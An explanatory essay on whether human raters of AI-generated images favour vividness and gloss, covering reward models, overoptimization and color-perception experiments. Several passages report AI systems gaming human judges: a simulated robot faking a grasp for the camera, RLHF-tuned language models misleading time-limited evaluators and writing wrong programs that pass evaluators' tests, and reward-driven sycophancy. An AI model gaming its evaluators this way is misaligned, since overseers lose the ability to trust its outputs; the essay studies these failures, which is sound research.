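# Do human raters reward the same surface features that image reward models exploit?

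## How human choices between images become a reward signal

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 or FLUX, produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Software can check some properties of the picture, such as whether it shows three dogs when the prompt asks for three, but no formula measures whether a picture is good, so developers ask people. A rater is a person who scores, ranks or chooses between images for a dataset, a study or a public leaderboard. Raters are slow and expensive, so developers also train a second model, the reward model, to predict which image people will prefer. It takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number, which developers use to compare generators, pick the best of many images or train a generator further.

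Training an image generator hard against the reward model's score often makes its pictures glossy, oversaturated and crowded with detail while the score keeps climbing. Researchers usually treat this as a defect of the reward model, and they detect it by asking people again. But they fitted the reward model to people's choices, so it is an open question whether raters themselves reward strong color and gloss. The answer depends partly on how researchers collect and use those choices.

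### From the rater's screen to a dataset

The simplest method is to show a person two images and ask which they prefer. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which a user types a prompt, sees two images and either picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and this repeats until the user changes the prompt. The team also piloted versions with two and four images and no tie option, but two images with a tie option gave the best engagement and agreement between raters. Their experiments used 583,747 training examples from 4,375 volunteers who came through social media and wanted the images for themselves.

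For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired contractors instead, 50 in all, none with special training in art. For each training prompt in their Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2), one rater ranked four images, most from different generators and some real photographs. Each ranking yields six pairs, so 107,515 rankings became 645,090 comparisons.

In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), raters first graded each image on seven-point scales and ticked boxes for faults such as distorted bodies. They then sorted the four to nine images for each prompt into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images per slot. The resulting dataset, ImageRewardDB, contains 136,892 comparison pairs from 8,878 prompts.

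Later collections are larger and stricter. For *HPSv3* (2025), 9 to 19 raters judged each newly annotated pair, and only pairs above a 95 percent confidence level for agreement went into training. This filter removes noise, but it also removes pairs on which raters split, which might bias the data toward differences that most people notice immediately. Older datasets are still used. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on tuning image generators that work in a few steps, uses the second edition of Pick-a-Pic, with 851,293 pairs, and the benchmark prompts of Wu and colleagues.

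### From choices to a score

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparison in which every item has a hidden strength and only differences in strength matter. Take two images, A and B, made from the same prompt, with scores s(A) and s(B). The probability that a rater chooses A is the logistic function of the score difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

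Suppose image A scores 2.0 and image B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being chosen. With equal scores the chance is 50 percent, and with a difference of 2 it is 88 percent. Adding ten points to both scores does not change A's chance.

Training uses the same formula to learn scores from recorded choices. The scores start out poor. The model predicts each choice, and the training procedure adjusts it according to how much probability it gave to the image the rater chose. If the rater chose A in the example, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the rater chose B, the penalty is −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and the adjustment moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Xu and colleagues write their loss in this logistic form. Kirstain and colleagues and Wu and colleagues write theirs as a softmax over the two scores, which is the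 same function. Pick-a-Pic counts a tie as half a vote for each image.

Even a small preference affects the scores this procedure produces, if raters hold it consistently. If raters picked the more vivid of two otherwise equal images 60 times in 100, the best-fitting score gap would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points in favor of vividness. The label records only which image won, so we can't tell from the data whether the rater enjoyed the colors or mistook strong color for sharpness.

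The scoring function is usually a modified vision-language model. The reward models PickScore, from Kirstain and colleagues, and HPSv2, from Wu and colleagues, both start from CLIP, a model that turns texts and images into vectors and measures how well they match. HPSv2 takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels, while the Stable Diffusion images in its dataset are 512 by 512. Shrinking an image preserves its overall color and lighting better than small details such as a malformed finger, so the score can't reflect some of what a careful rater could see.

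HPSv2 matched 83.3 percent of individual human choices on the HPD v2 test set, while two raters agreed with each other 78.1 percent of the time. On Pick-a-Pic, PickScore reached 70.5 percent, against 68.0 percent for human annotators and 56.8 percent for random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman but note that their annotators, who were friends and colleagues, did not know what the person who wrote the prompt had in mind. The ImageReward annotators agreed with each other only about 65 percent of the time. These agreement rates leave plenty of room for personal taste, and a reward model learns something closer to an average taste than to any one rater's opinion.

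### Proxy, gold standard and overoptimization

The mildest use of a score is to select among generated images. For each of 100 prompts, Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images and kept the one that PickScore rated highest. People preferred it to a random image from the unmodified prompt in 71.4 percent of comparisons. A score can also rank generators. When the team computed Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, for 45 generator settings, the ratings from PickScore correlated at 0.79 with those from real users' choices.

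Preference tuning changes the generator itself. In Xu and colleagues' method, the reward model scores a nearly finished image, and training adjusts the generator's parameters to raise that score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of images to make the preferred image more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original generator. The pairs can come from people or from a reward model's scores.

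Public leaderboards also use human choices to rank image generators. On LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt and picks between images from two generators, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most models in LMArena's open-weight text-to-image ranking have had some form of preference tuning. Earlier human choices have therefore already shaped many of the generators that visitors compare.

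A reward score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Researchers check it against human judgment, the gold standard. Overoptimization means continuing to raise the proxy after the thing it stands for has stopped improving. *MIRA* (2025) illustrates this with a reward that measures only the brightness of the image and a prompt that asks for a black animal. After 50 optimization steps, an earlier method produces an overly white, unrealistic picture with an excellent score. A learned score can fail in the same way, but nobody knows beforehand which property the optimization will exaggerate.

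Researchers commonly call this failure reward hacking, but their definitions differ in an important way. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as optimizing an imperfect proxy at the expense of the true objective. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as scores rising while humans judge the images to be worse. The second definition is easier to apply because it replaces the true objective with human judgment, but faults that raters overlook or enjoy would not count as reward hacking under it.

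### What the raters were asked to do

The instructions to raters differ noticeably across the three older datasets. Pick-a-Pic has the shortest, which Mannering and colleagues quote as "Click the image you personally prefer." It lets users weigh color, accuracy and subject however they like.

In a guidance document, Wu and colleagues asked their labelers to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and to consider two aspects, image quality and alignment, which means how well the picture matches the prompt. Labelers were to put the more attractive and better-made image first even if its rival fit the prompt better. For example, if the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, a clean picture that shows elf ears instead of horns outranks a blurry one with structural errors. Labelers were to reread the prompt and let alignment decide only when two images were about equally appealing.

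Xu and colleagues instructed their raters to look for alignment, fidelity and harmlessness. The document for raters defines fidelity as being true to the object's shape and characteristics. For example, a unicorn has one horn and Spider-Man has two legs. For most tasks, fidelity and harmlessness outweigh alignment. This set of instructions relies on taste the least of the three, but doesn't exclude it, since elsewhere the paper describes fidelity as including whether objects are "aesthetically pleasing".

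Wu and colleagues also used ChatGPT to remove style words and modifiers about resolution, sharpness, light and image quality from users' prompts. This made the prompts easier to read and fairer to generators that had not been trained on such words. It also meant that labelers could not tell whether the user had asked for the dramatic lighting or sharp detail they saw in a picture.

### Surface features and how to measure them

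A surface feature is a property that a viewer sees at a glance and that an editor could change without altering what the picture shows or whether it is correct. Most color measures use a color space such as CIELAB, which describes each color by its lightness L and two coordinates, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow). Both coordinates are zero for neutral gray.

| Feature | What it is | A way to measure it |
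|---|---|---|
| Brightness | How light the picture is overall | Mean luminance, or mean L |
| Chroma | Strength of a color relative to a white in the same lighting | Distance from gray, √(a² + b²) |
| Saturation | Strength of a color relative to its own brightness | Chroma divided by L, or (max − min)/max over the red, green and blue values |
| Contrast | Spread between light and dark areas | Standard deviation of luminance across pixels |
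| Detail | Amount of fine texture and edges | Share of pixels on edges, or energy at high spatial frequencies |
| Gloss | How shiny the surfaces look | Raters' gloss judgments, or the reflectance setting in a computer-rendered scene |
| Lighting | Direction, softness and warmth of the light | Light settings in a rendered or photographed scene |

Chroma and saturation are easy to confuse. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 100 has a saturation of 0.5 by the simple formula in the table. Halving all three values darkens the pixel and lowers its chroma, but its saturation stays at 0.5. A dark picture can therefore have high saturation and low chroma, and two studies of "vivid color" may have measured different things.

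The features also differ in how easily an experimenter can isolate them. Saturation, brightness and contrast can be changed in an image file without changing the content. Detail is harder to isolate because adding it may change the content too, for example by giving a castle extra towers. Changing gloss or lighting usually requires a rendered scene or a second photograph.

Preference researchers have made little use of such measures. Wu and colleagues plot the distributions of luminance and chrominance (the color part of the image signal) for each generator in the HPD v2 test set, but only for reference. They do not test whether raters preferred the more colorful images.

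### What reward models do with color and detail

The most direct comparison of reward models comes from inpainting, the task of filling in a masked region of a picture. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generated 16 candidate fillings for each prompt and masked picture and scored them with one reward model. They then used the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates as the preferred and rejected examples for DPO. They repeated this with nine reward models and kept the other training settings the same, so differences between the resulting generators should come from the reward model.

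Shen and colleagues observed that HPSv2 favored bright lighting, vivid colors and complex, richly detailed compositions, while PickScore favored dim lighting, muted colors and simple compositions. They inspected sample images and did not measure luminance or saturation, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Their score tables do show that the two models' scores can move in opposite directions. When they trained BrushNet, one of their two base generators, on PickScore's pairs, its PickScore on one benchmark rose from 22.13 to 22.25 while its HPSv2 score fell from 27.51 to 27.32.

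The same bias hurt BrushNet and helped FLUX.1 Fill. BrushNet already makes vibrant images, and training it on HPSv2's pairs made them excessively bright and overly intricate, with unnatural colors. FLUX.1 Fill makes plain images, and Shen and colleagues found its results pleasing after training with the same reward model. They also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its scores were consistent with this, though GPT-4 is another proxy for human preference. BrushNet's score rose from 79.4 to 79.9 with HPSv2 and to 82.7 with PickScore, while FLUX.1 Fill's rose from 83.9 to 84.7 with HPSv2 and to 84.2 with PickScore.

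Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning, with the human preference score of Wu and colleagues (HPS) as the only reward. Judging whole images by eye, they saw vibrant backgrounds and striking colors that often made the pictures oversaturated and unrealistic. On a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, the larger version of the generator gained in aesthetics (0.55 to 0.65) and lost in realism (0.55 to 0.47), which fits the idea that the reward improves surface features at the expense of substance. The smaller version gained in both aesthetics (0.38 to 0.61) and realism (0.36 to 0.45), which fits that idea less well. It was weaker to begin with and may have had more to learn from the reward.

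The team also assembled pairs in which one image was clean and the other had structural faults such as distorted objects. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 of 202 pairs, barely better than chance. A generator trained to maximize such a score would lose little reward by producing these faults.

In another case, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that training against HPSv2 made images severely oversaturated from about step 160, while the reward was still rising. When training used UnifiedReward, a reward model built on a multimodal language model, the images drifted toward an unnatural dark style.

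Reward models therefore do not all favor saturation. HPS and HPSv2 push saturation upward in all three studies, while PickScore and UnifiedReward have pushed toward darker pictures. More saturation is also not always a fault, and *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) lists richer color saturation among the improvements from its training method. It is unclear why HPSv2 and PickScore differ so much, since both are versions of CLIP fitted to human choices with practically the same loss. Their raters, source images and instructions all differed, and none of these studies separates their effects. In an audit of how reward models score faces, Mannering and colleagues suggest that the wording of the instructions may play a part.

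A reward model's bias does not necessarily reflect a bias in the people whose choices trained it, so finding out whether raters reward color requires testing the raters. Kirstain and colleagues remark that humans typically prefer more vivid images, yet PickScore, the model they trained on human choices, favored muted ones in the inpainting study.

### Liking a feature and mistaking it for quality

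If such a test finds that people choose the more saturated image, the result is compatible with three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

People may simply like the feature. Kirstain and colleagues suggested only this, and as a guess, to explain why a standard metric of how closely generated images resemble real photographs ranked generators in nearly the opposite order from their human raters (a correlation of −0.90). They suggested that settings that produce vivid images please people and also make the images less like ordinary photographs. Someone who prefers a vivid sunset and knows that it is exaggerated has not made a mistake. Researchers can show that people like a feature by changing only that feature and recording which version people choose.

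People may also mistake a surface feature for quality, believing that the more vivid picture is sharper, more realistic or closer to the prompt when it is not. Preference votes cannot show this, so the experimenter has to ask raters about quality itself, using images whose real quality is known. Preferably, the experimenter also compares each rater's quick answer with their considered judgment, the answer they would give after inspecting the image with enough time and the relevant information.

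Neither of the other two claims implies that a generator can raise its ratings through the feature without getting better. If people like a little extra color but dislike a lot, they will give lower ratings to excess color that a reward model fails to penalize. But a generator could also gain when raters simply like the color and make no mistake, if its developer takes the extra votes as evidence of better anatomy or closer attention to the prompt. Showing that this happens requires ratings from before and after the feature changed, and a separate check that nothing else about the images improved.

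## When a human verdict can be gamed

Researchers can't rely on ratings alone to find out whether a generator can raise its ratings without getting better. A human verdict can be gamed if some change to an image makes it judged more favorably under the actual rating conditions but not after careful consideration. Rating conditions include viewing time, the number of images on the screen, the wording of the question and the rater's pay.

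Suppose a generator brightens the sky in a picture, and a rater likes the change at a glance. If the rater still likes it after a minute of inspection, the extra vote was deserved. But if the bright sky drew attention away from a melted hand, and the rater changes their mind on noticing the hand, the first verdict was gamed. This can happen without anyone intending it, because tuning reinforces whatever raises the score.

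### How rating conditions can change a choice

The Bradley–Terry model gives each image a single score. To allow for rating conditions, we can split the difference between two images into a surface part and a quality part:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_s × S + w_q × Q)))

Here S is A's lead over B on surface features, and Q is A's lead on quality, which includes correct anatomy and agreement with the prompt. The weights w_s and w_q are how much each lead matters to raters, and they may differ between a quick look and a careful one.

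This example uses made-up numbers. Image B is a generator's original output. Image A is the same picture after a change that made it glossier but slightly damaged it, so A scores 1.5 higher than B on surface features and 0.5 lower on quality. Quick raters give surface features a weight of 1.0 and quality a weight of 0.5, so A's total advantage is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, and it wins about 78 percent of choices. Careful raters use weights of 0.2 and 1.5, so the total is 0.3 − 0.75 = −0.45, and A wins about 39 percent. The verdict can be gamed because the change helps the image with quick raters but hurts it with careful ones.

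With these weights, the same surface gain would game the verdict at any loss of quality between 0.2 and 3. If the loss were smaller than 0.2, careful raters would also prefer the changed image, so the change would be an improvement by the raters' own standards, but a smaller one than the quick votes suggest. With no loss, for example, A would win 82 percent of quick choices and 57 percent of careful ones.

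Psychologists have long suspected that the weight people give to a piece of information depends on how the experimenter asks the question. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) named this idea in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) had people predict market values and course grades. People gave more weight to information that came in the same form as the answer.

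None of this shows that quick raters overweight gloss. The experiments in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* might even suggest the opposite. People compared options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. They favored the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when they chose between the options than when they adjusted one to match the other or put a money value on each. If raters consider correct anatomy more important than color, asking them to choose between images should lead them to favor the one with correct anatomy more often than those other methods would.

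The weighted sum may also be the wrong description. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ranked gambles differently when they rated their attractiveness than when they named a buying price, but the data did not fit contingent weighting. They concluded that the method of asking changes the judgment process itself. Similarly, a hurried rater may never look at the hands. The test for gameability would still work then, because it compares only the verdicts.

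### Why more raters may not help

The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to collect more of them. In the example, this makes matters worse:

| Raters | One rater picks A | Majority of 5 picks A | Majority of 25 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 78% | 92% | 99.9% |
| Careful | 39% | 30% | 13% |

These figures assume that raters vote independently. Voting reduces random error because one rater's slip in favor of A tends to cancel another's in favor of B. A bias that all the raters share does not cancel, and adding votes makes the biased result more certain. Condorcet's jury theorem, which rests on the same arithmetic, shows that a large enough majority of independent voters is almost certainly right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certainly wrong if each is right less than half the time.

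Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, found a shared bias in a task with clear right answers. Over a season, American football fans wagered more than $20,000 on games with a point spread, a handicap that the favorite must overcome for a bet on it to win. The researchers used spreads that put favorites at a disadvantage, but the crowd bet on favorites more often than on underdogs, even when the fans knew about the disadvantage. The bias grew over the season. It disappeared when fans were asked to estimate the difference in points instead, and it is encouraging for anyone who designs rating tasks that changing the question had this effect.

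Raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias for that reason alone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider this possibility for people who compare language model outputs in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which offers a hypothesis and some arithmetic but no evidence yet that it happens in practice. Suppose strained raters produce 20 percent of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of output. The overall preference for that kind of output then rises by 3 points, say from 50 to 53 percent, and collecting more labels in the same way will not remove the increase.

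They also distinguish this shift from correlation between raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Correlation makes the average less precise, but the 3-point shift occurs even if the raters are fully independent.

Checks on agreement between raters cannot detect a bias that the raters share either. HPSv3's filter, which keeps only pairs on which raters strongly agree, would be more likely to keep the pair in the example if the raters judged quickly than if they judged carefully.

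### Why optimization matters

A small shared bias does little harm among ordinary images. Suppose two images for the same prompt are equally good but differ by 0.2 on surface. Under the quick weights, the more striking image is chosen 55 percent of the time, and a quality lead of just 0.4 for the other image would make the two equally likely to be chosen. The better image will usually win as long as quality varies more than surface from one image to the next.

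If developers tune a generator on these choices, it can change this by adding gloss to every picture it makes. With a surface lead of 3, its picture beats an equally good plain one 95 percent of the time, and it still wins more than half of quick choices until its quality has fallen by 6.

The same thing can happen through a reward model. In the standard method, training maximizes the learned score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a bias that shifts raters' preference for one output over another from 50 to 53 percent adds about 0.12 to the difference in score between them. If the two outputs were equally likely at first and would have had equal scores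 without the bias, a λ of 0.1 makes the favored output 3.3 times as likely as the other, which gives it 77 percent of their combined probability. With the same bias and a λ of 0.05, it gets 92 percent.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this kind of growth occurs. They study language models' tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the mathematics holds for any property of an output. Under weak optimization, a property spreads if outputs with it score higher on average than outputs without it. Strong optimization favors the highest scores, so a property can spread even if it lowers the average, provided a few outputs with it score extremely well. Tuning a generator on a dataset could therefore make its pictures more vivid even if vivid images lose slightly more often than they win in that dataset.

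They tested the prediction on prompts that contained a mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then selected the highest-scoring of N fresh answers. Raising N increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. So the reward models' bias predicted the direction of the change, at least for text. The experiment did not measure how much of that bias came from raters.

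The weighted-choice model probably overstates how far an image generator could game human raters. The formula gives each extra unit of a surface feature the same benefit, but raters may turn against color once there is too much of it. Their ratings could then match a reward model's over part of the range and still reveal where it rewards too much color.

### Two precedents outside image generation

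For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems on people's choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's post about this research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the best-known case of a gamed human verdict. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved because they saw only a flat image from one angle.

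OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could easily judge depth. This did not require more evaluators or a different learning method. The post gives no figures, so this case shows that such gaming can happen but not how often.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the language-model version of preference tuning. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct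 judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before tuning | Wrong outputs accepted after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators put in no less effort after tuning. Readers still used their full three minutes, and programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The right answers for the reading task came from three to five people who worked without a time limit, so those answers are a reasonable proxy for considered judgment.

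The programming task also shows how a model can learn to exploit the shortcuts evaluators use. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After tuning, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. Similarly, if image raters use sharpness or strong color as a shortcut for judging quality, a generator could learn to produce those features in poor images.

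Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found serious problems in the reading task. The reward models never received the story, and the language model received only a short part of it. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to determine the answer. A model without that information has little chance of answering correctly, so it can only learn to make its answers sound convincing. About 30 percent of the programming problems were also cut short.

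Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading task with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the earlier result. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

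The original authors replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates human supervisors without time to check a long text. They stand by their claim but concede that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

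The dispute is mostly about whether normal tuning produces misleading outputs. The human measurements are still informative because people working under time limits did accept more wrong answers from the tuned models. The criticism also has a parallel in image generation. HPSv2 scores images after shrinking them, so a generator that maximizes its score may gain more from color than from well-formed fingers.

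### The objection from taste

Answers and programs can be wrong, but it is less clear that a person can be wrong about which picture they like. One objection is that in matters of taste, the rater's preference is itself the standard, so there is nothing to game. If a Pick-a-Pic user clicked the glossier of two pictures made from their own prompt, it is hard to see why that choice would be a mistake.

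Voting theory gives the objection some support. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the theorems' main metaphysical assumption is that one alternative is objectively correct. If none is, a majority cannot be wrong, and the table of quick and careful panels only describes two groups with different tastes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also acknowledges that some tasks may have no single correct preference, since one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long.

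A quick verdict may also deserve as much weight as a slow one, because people look at many pictures for no longer than a rater does. A minute of inspection may reveal faults that would never have bothered anyone.

One reply is that verdicts can reverse when the conditions change. If the same person picks A at a glance and B after a minute, her preference doesn't settle which image is better, because she has preferred both. Such reversals violate procedure invariance, which *Preference Reversals in Judgment and Choice* (Selart, 1994) describes as the principle that a person's order of preference must stay the same however someone asks for it. People may also rank options differently when they judge each one alone instead of side by side.

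When a rater reverses a quick verdict after a longer look, the reversal alone does not show which verdict to trust. According to Slovic and colleagues, people construct their preferences while answering and do not merely reveal them. If so, the slower verdict is constructed too. It deserves more trust than the first if the rater has learned something, such as that the woman in the picture has six fingers, and would withdraw the earlier choice because of it. The case for it is weaker if the rater has merely grown tired of the colors. The better test also depends on how the image will be used, since a glance may be right for a thumbnail but not for a poster or a textbook illustration.

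The objection is much weaker when raters judge fidelity. Suppose they are asked which of two pictures better matches a prompt for three dogs, and an experimenter raises the saturation of one picture without changing the dogs. If raters then judge that picture to be a more accurate match than before, they are mistaken, regardless of their taste in color.

Experimenters must still make sure that the feature is irrelevant to what raters are judging. Color is relevant when the prompt asks for a neon sign or when raters judge whether a photograph looks realistic. ImageReward's definition of fidelity includes whether objects are pleasing to look at. Raters may also use an accuracy scale to record that they like a picture. People can separate accuracy from liking at least sometimes, since viewers in color experiments have preferred colors that they themselves judged unnatural.

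Prompts give another reason to think a human verdict can be gamed. If a prompt describes a street in flat gray light and raters choose a version with a golden sunset, they really do prefer the sunset, but the user didn't ask for it. This argument is weak for Pick-a-Pic, whose users may have changed their minds on seeing the sunset. It is stronger for HPD v2, whose labelers put appeal first and judged images against trimmed versions of other people's prompts. If a labeler would switch to the gray street after reading the full prompt, the original verdict was gamed, even though the labeler's taste hasn't changed.

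## Experiments that change only color and contrast

Thirty years before Pick-a-Pic, color scientists showed people versions of one photograph that differed only in color, so any consistent difference in the viewers' judgments had to come from the color. The researchers also looked for the point at which viewers start to dislike added color.

### Multiplying the chroma of a photograph

Fedorovskaya, Blommaert and de Ridder (1993), in *Perceptual Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes*, changed the chroma of digitized photographs and had people rate the quality, naturalness and colorfulness of the results. They concluded that people generally prefer images more colorful than the originals.

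Two years later, in *Naturalness and image quality*, de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995) compared changes in chroma with changes in hue. They worked in CIELUV, which, like CIELAB, places each pixel's color on a plane with gray at the center, where the direction from gray is the hue. To make a photograph more colorful, they multiplied every pixel's chroma by the same constant and left lightness and hue unchanged.

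A pixel at (30, 40) on the color plane has a chroma of √(30² + 40²) = 50. Multiplying the chroma by 1.2 moves the pixel to (36, 48), which has a chroma of 60 and lies in the same direction from the origin, so the color gets stronger but the hue stays the same. A gray pixel has zero chroma, so it stays gray whatever the multiplier. In a photograph of gray cliffs under a blue sky, almost all of the change would be in the sky.

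Ten subjects rated the quality and naturalness of the altered photographs on numerical scales. Both ratings fell as soon as the hues departed from those of the original. Changes in chroma affected the ratings less. Quality and naturalness generally rose and fell together, but there was a small, systematic deviation when chroma varied. The subjects preferred more colorful images, even though they rated them as somewhat unnatural.

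The raters probably didn't mistake strong color for realism, since they rated realism separately and gave it a lower score. The result fits the simpler claim that people like a little extra color. It also shows that they don't like every conspicuous change, because they gave lower ratings to shifts in hue, which are also easy to see.

*Influence of chroma variations on naturalness and image quality of stereoscopic images* describes a similar experiment with twenty participants and two natural scenes. It tested Janssen and Blommaert's theory that a good image must be both useful, meaning viewers can tell things apart, and natural, meaning they can recognize what they see. Multiplying chroma pushes colors further apart, which should make the picture more useful without making it more natural. As in the earlier work, participants preferred higher chroma when they rated quality than when they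 rated naturalness. The difference was small but statistically significant.

If the theory is right, some extra color also helps people see what is in the picture. But participants only gave ratings and did not have to find or identify anything, so the experiment doesn't show that they saw more. In another part of the experiment, adding stereoscopic depth raised only naturalness, although the theory predicted that it would raise both ratings.

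### Where the taste for color runs out

In a later paper, also called *Naturalness and Image Quality*, de Ridder (1996) varied the saturation of photographs at several levels of lightness. Ratings of colorfulness kept rising with average saturation, while ratings of quality and naturalness always rose to a peak and then fell. The preference for colorful, somewhat unnatural images was clearest at the original lightness and weakest in the darkest versions, so the same increase in saturation may please people less in a night scene than in a sunlit one.

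With an inverted U, whether people reward more color depends on how much the picture already has. The following ratings are made up, with a peak at 1.2 times the original chroma:

| Chroma relative to the original | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Across all seven images, the correlation between color and rating is zero, but a researcher who had only the first four would conclude that more color is always better. Extending a straight line through the first and fourth ratings gives 10.6 for the most colorful image, whose rating is 3.4.

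Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aesthetics Without Semantics* that much research on beauty relies on images with too narrow a range of ratings. Most image collections come from photography websites, where people rarely upload pictures they think are ugly. In AVA, a widely used collection of about 250,000 photographs, most images average between 4.5 and 6.5 on a ten-point scale. With such a narrow range, a researcher may overestimate the relation between an image feature and ratings, miss it, or mistake an inverted U for a steady rise.

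The team therefore made ugly images on purpose. They collected 5,684 pictures of natural scenes without people, animals or human-made objects, so that viewers would react less to the subject. Forty students edited 1,791 of these pictures with sliders for properties such as lightness, contrast, color balance, noise and blur. They tried to make 919 as beautiful as possible and 872 as ugly as possible. The researchers recorded the steps that produced the ugly versions and applied them at random to another 2,951 pictures. They used a crowdsourcing company to collect 100 ratings for each of the 10,426 original and edited images, on a scale from 1 (very ugly) to 5 (very beautiful).

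Adding the ugly images changed the relation between some image features and the ratings, and in some cases reversed it. We therefore can't infer how people would rate a picture with extreme colors from a positive link between colorfulness and beauty among ordinary photographs. This design isolates color less well than multiplying chroma does, because an edit that altered color could also add noise and blur the picture. A low rating for an oversaturated picture might be partly due to the noise or blur.

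The same problem could affect reward models. If people choose the more vivid image in most training pairs and few pairs include extremely saturated images, the training data provide little evidence that ratings fall when colors become too strong. A generator tuned on the resulting reward model may then produce colors far stronger than any the raters saw. This might explain some of the oversaturation that follows training on HPSv2, but none of these experiments tested a reward model.

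### Paintings with more or less color contrast

Abstract paintings, unlike photographs, have no natural appearance for viewers to compare them with. *Original art paintings are chosen over their “color-rotated” versions* (Laeng, Øvervoll and Ala-Pettersen, 2025) used 22 abstract paintings to test whether people prefer higher color contrast. Color contrast measures how far the colors in a picture lie from the picture's average color, with strong colors counting for more. It is different from contrast between light and dark.

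To calculate the score, Laeng and colleagues represent each pixel by its position on the color plane and scale the positions so that the average chroma is 1. They multiply each pixel's distance from the average color by the pixel's own chroma, then take the mean over all pixels. A picture that is half one color and half its equally strong opposite, such as red and green, scores 1. If the two colors are at right angles, it scores 0.71, and if the whole picture is one color, it scores 0.

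For an online experiment, the team made versions of each painting with color contrast raised or lowered by 15, 30 or 45 percent. Each of the 48 participants worked with only one of these levels. They saw every original twice, once beside its higher-contrast version and once beside its lower-contrast version, and each time clicked on the one they preferred.

At every level, participants tended to choose the version with higher color contrast, whether or not it was the original. Laeng and colleagues report the strength of this tendency as a correlation. If this tendency was equally strong for raised and lowered versions, the correlations correspond to the approximate shares below. The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to those shares.

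| Change in color contrast | Correlation | Share choosing higher contrast | Implied score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.24 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 72% | 0.92 |
| 45% | 0.50 | 75% | 1.10 |

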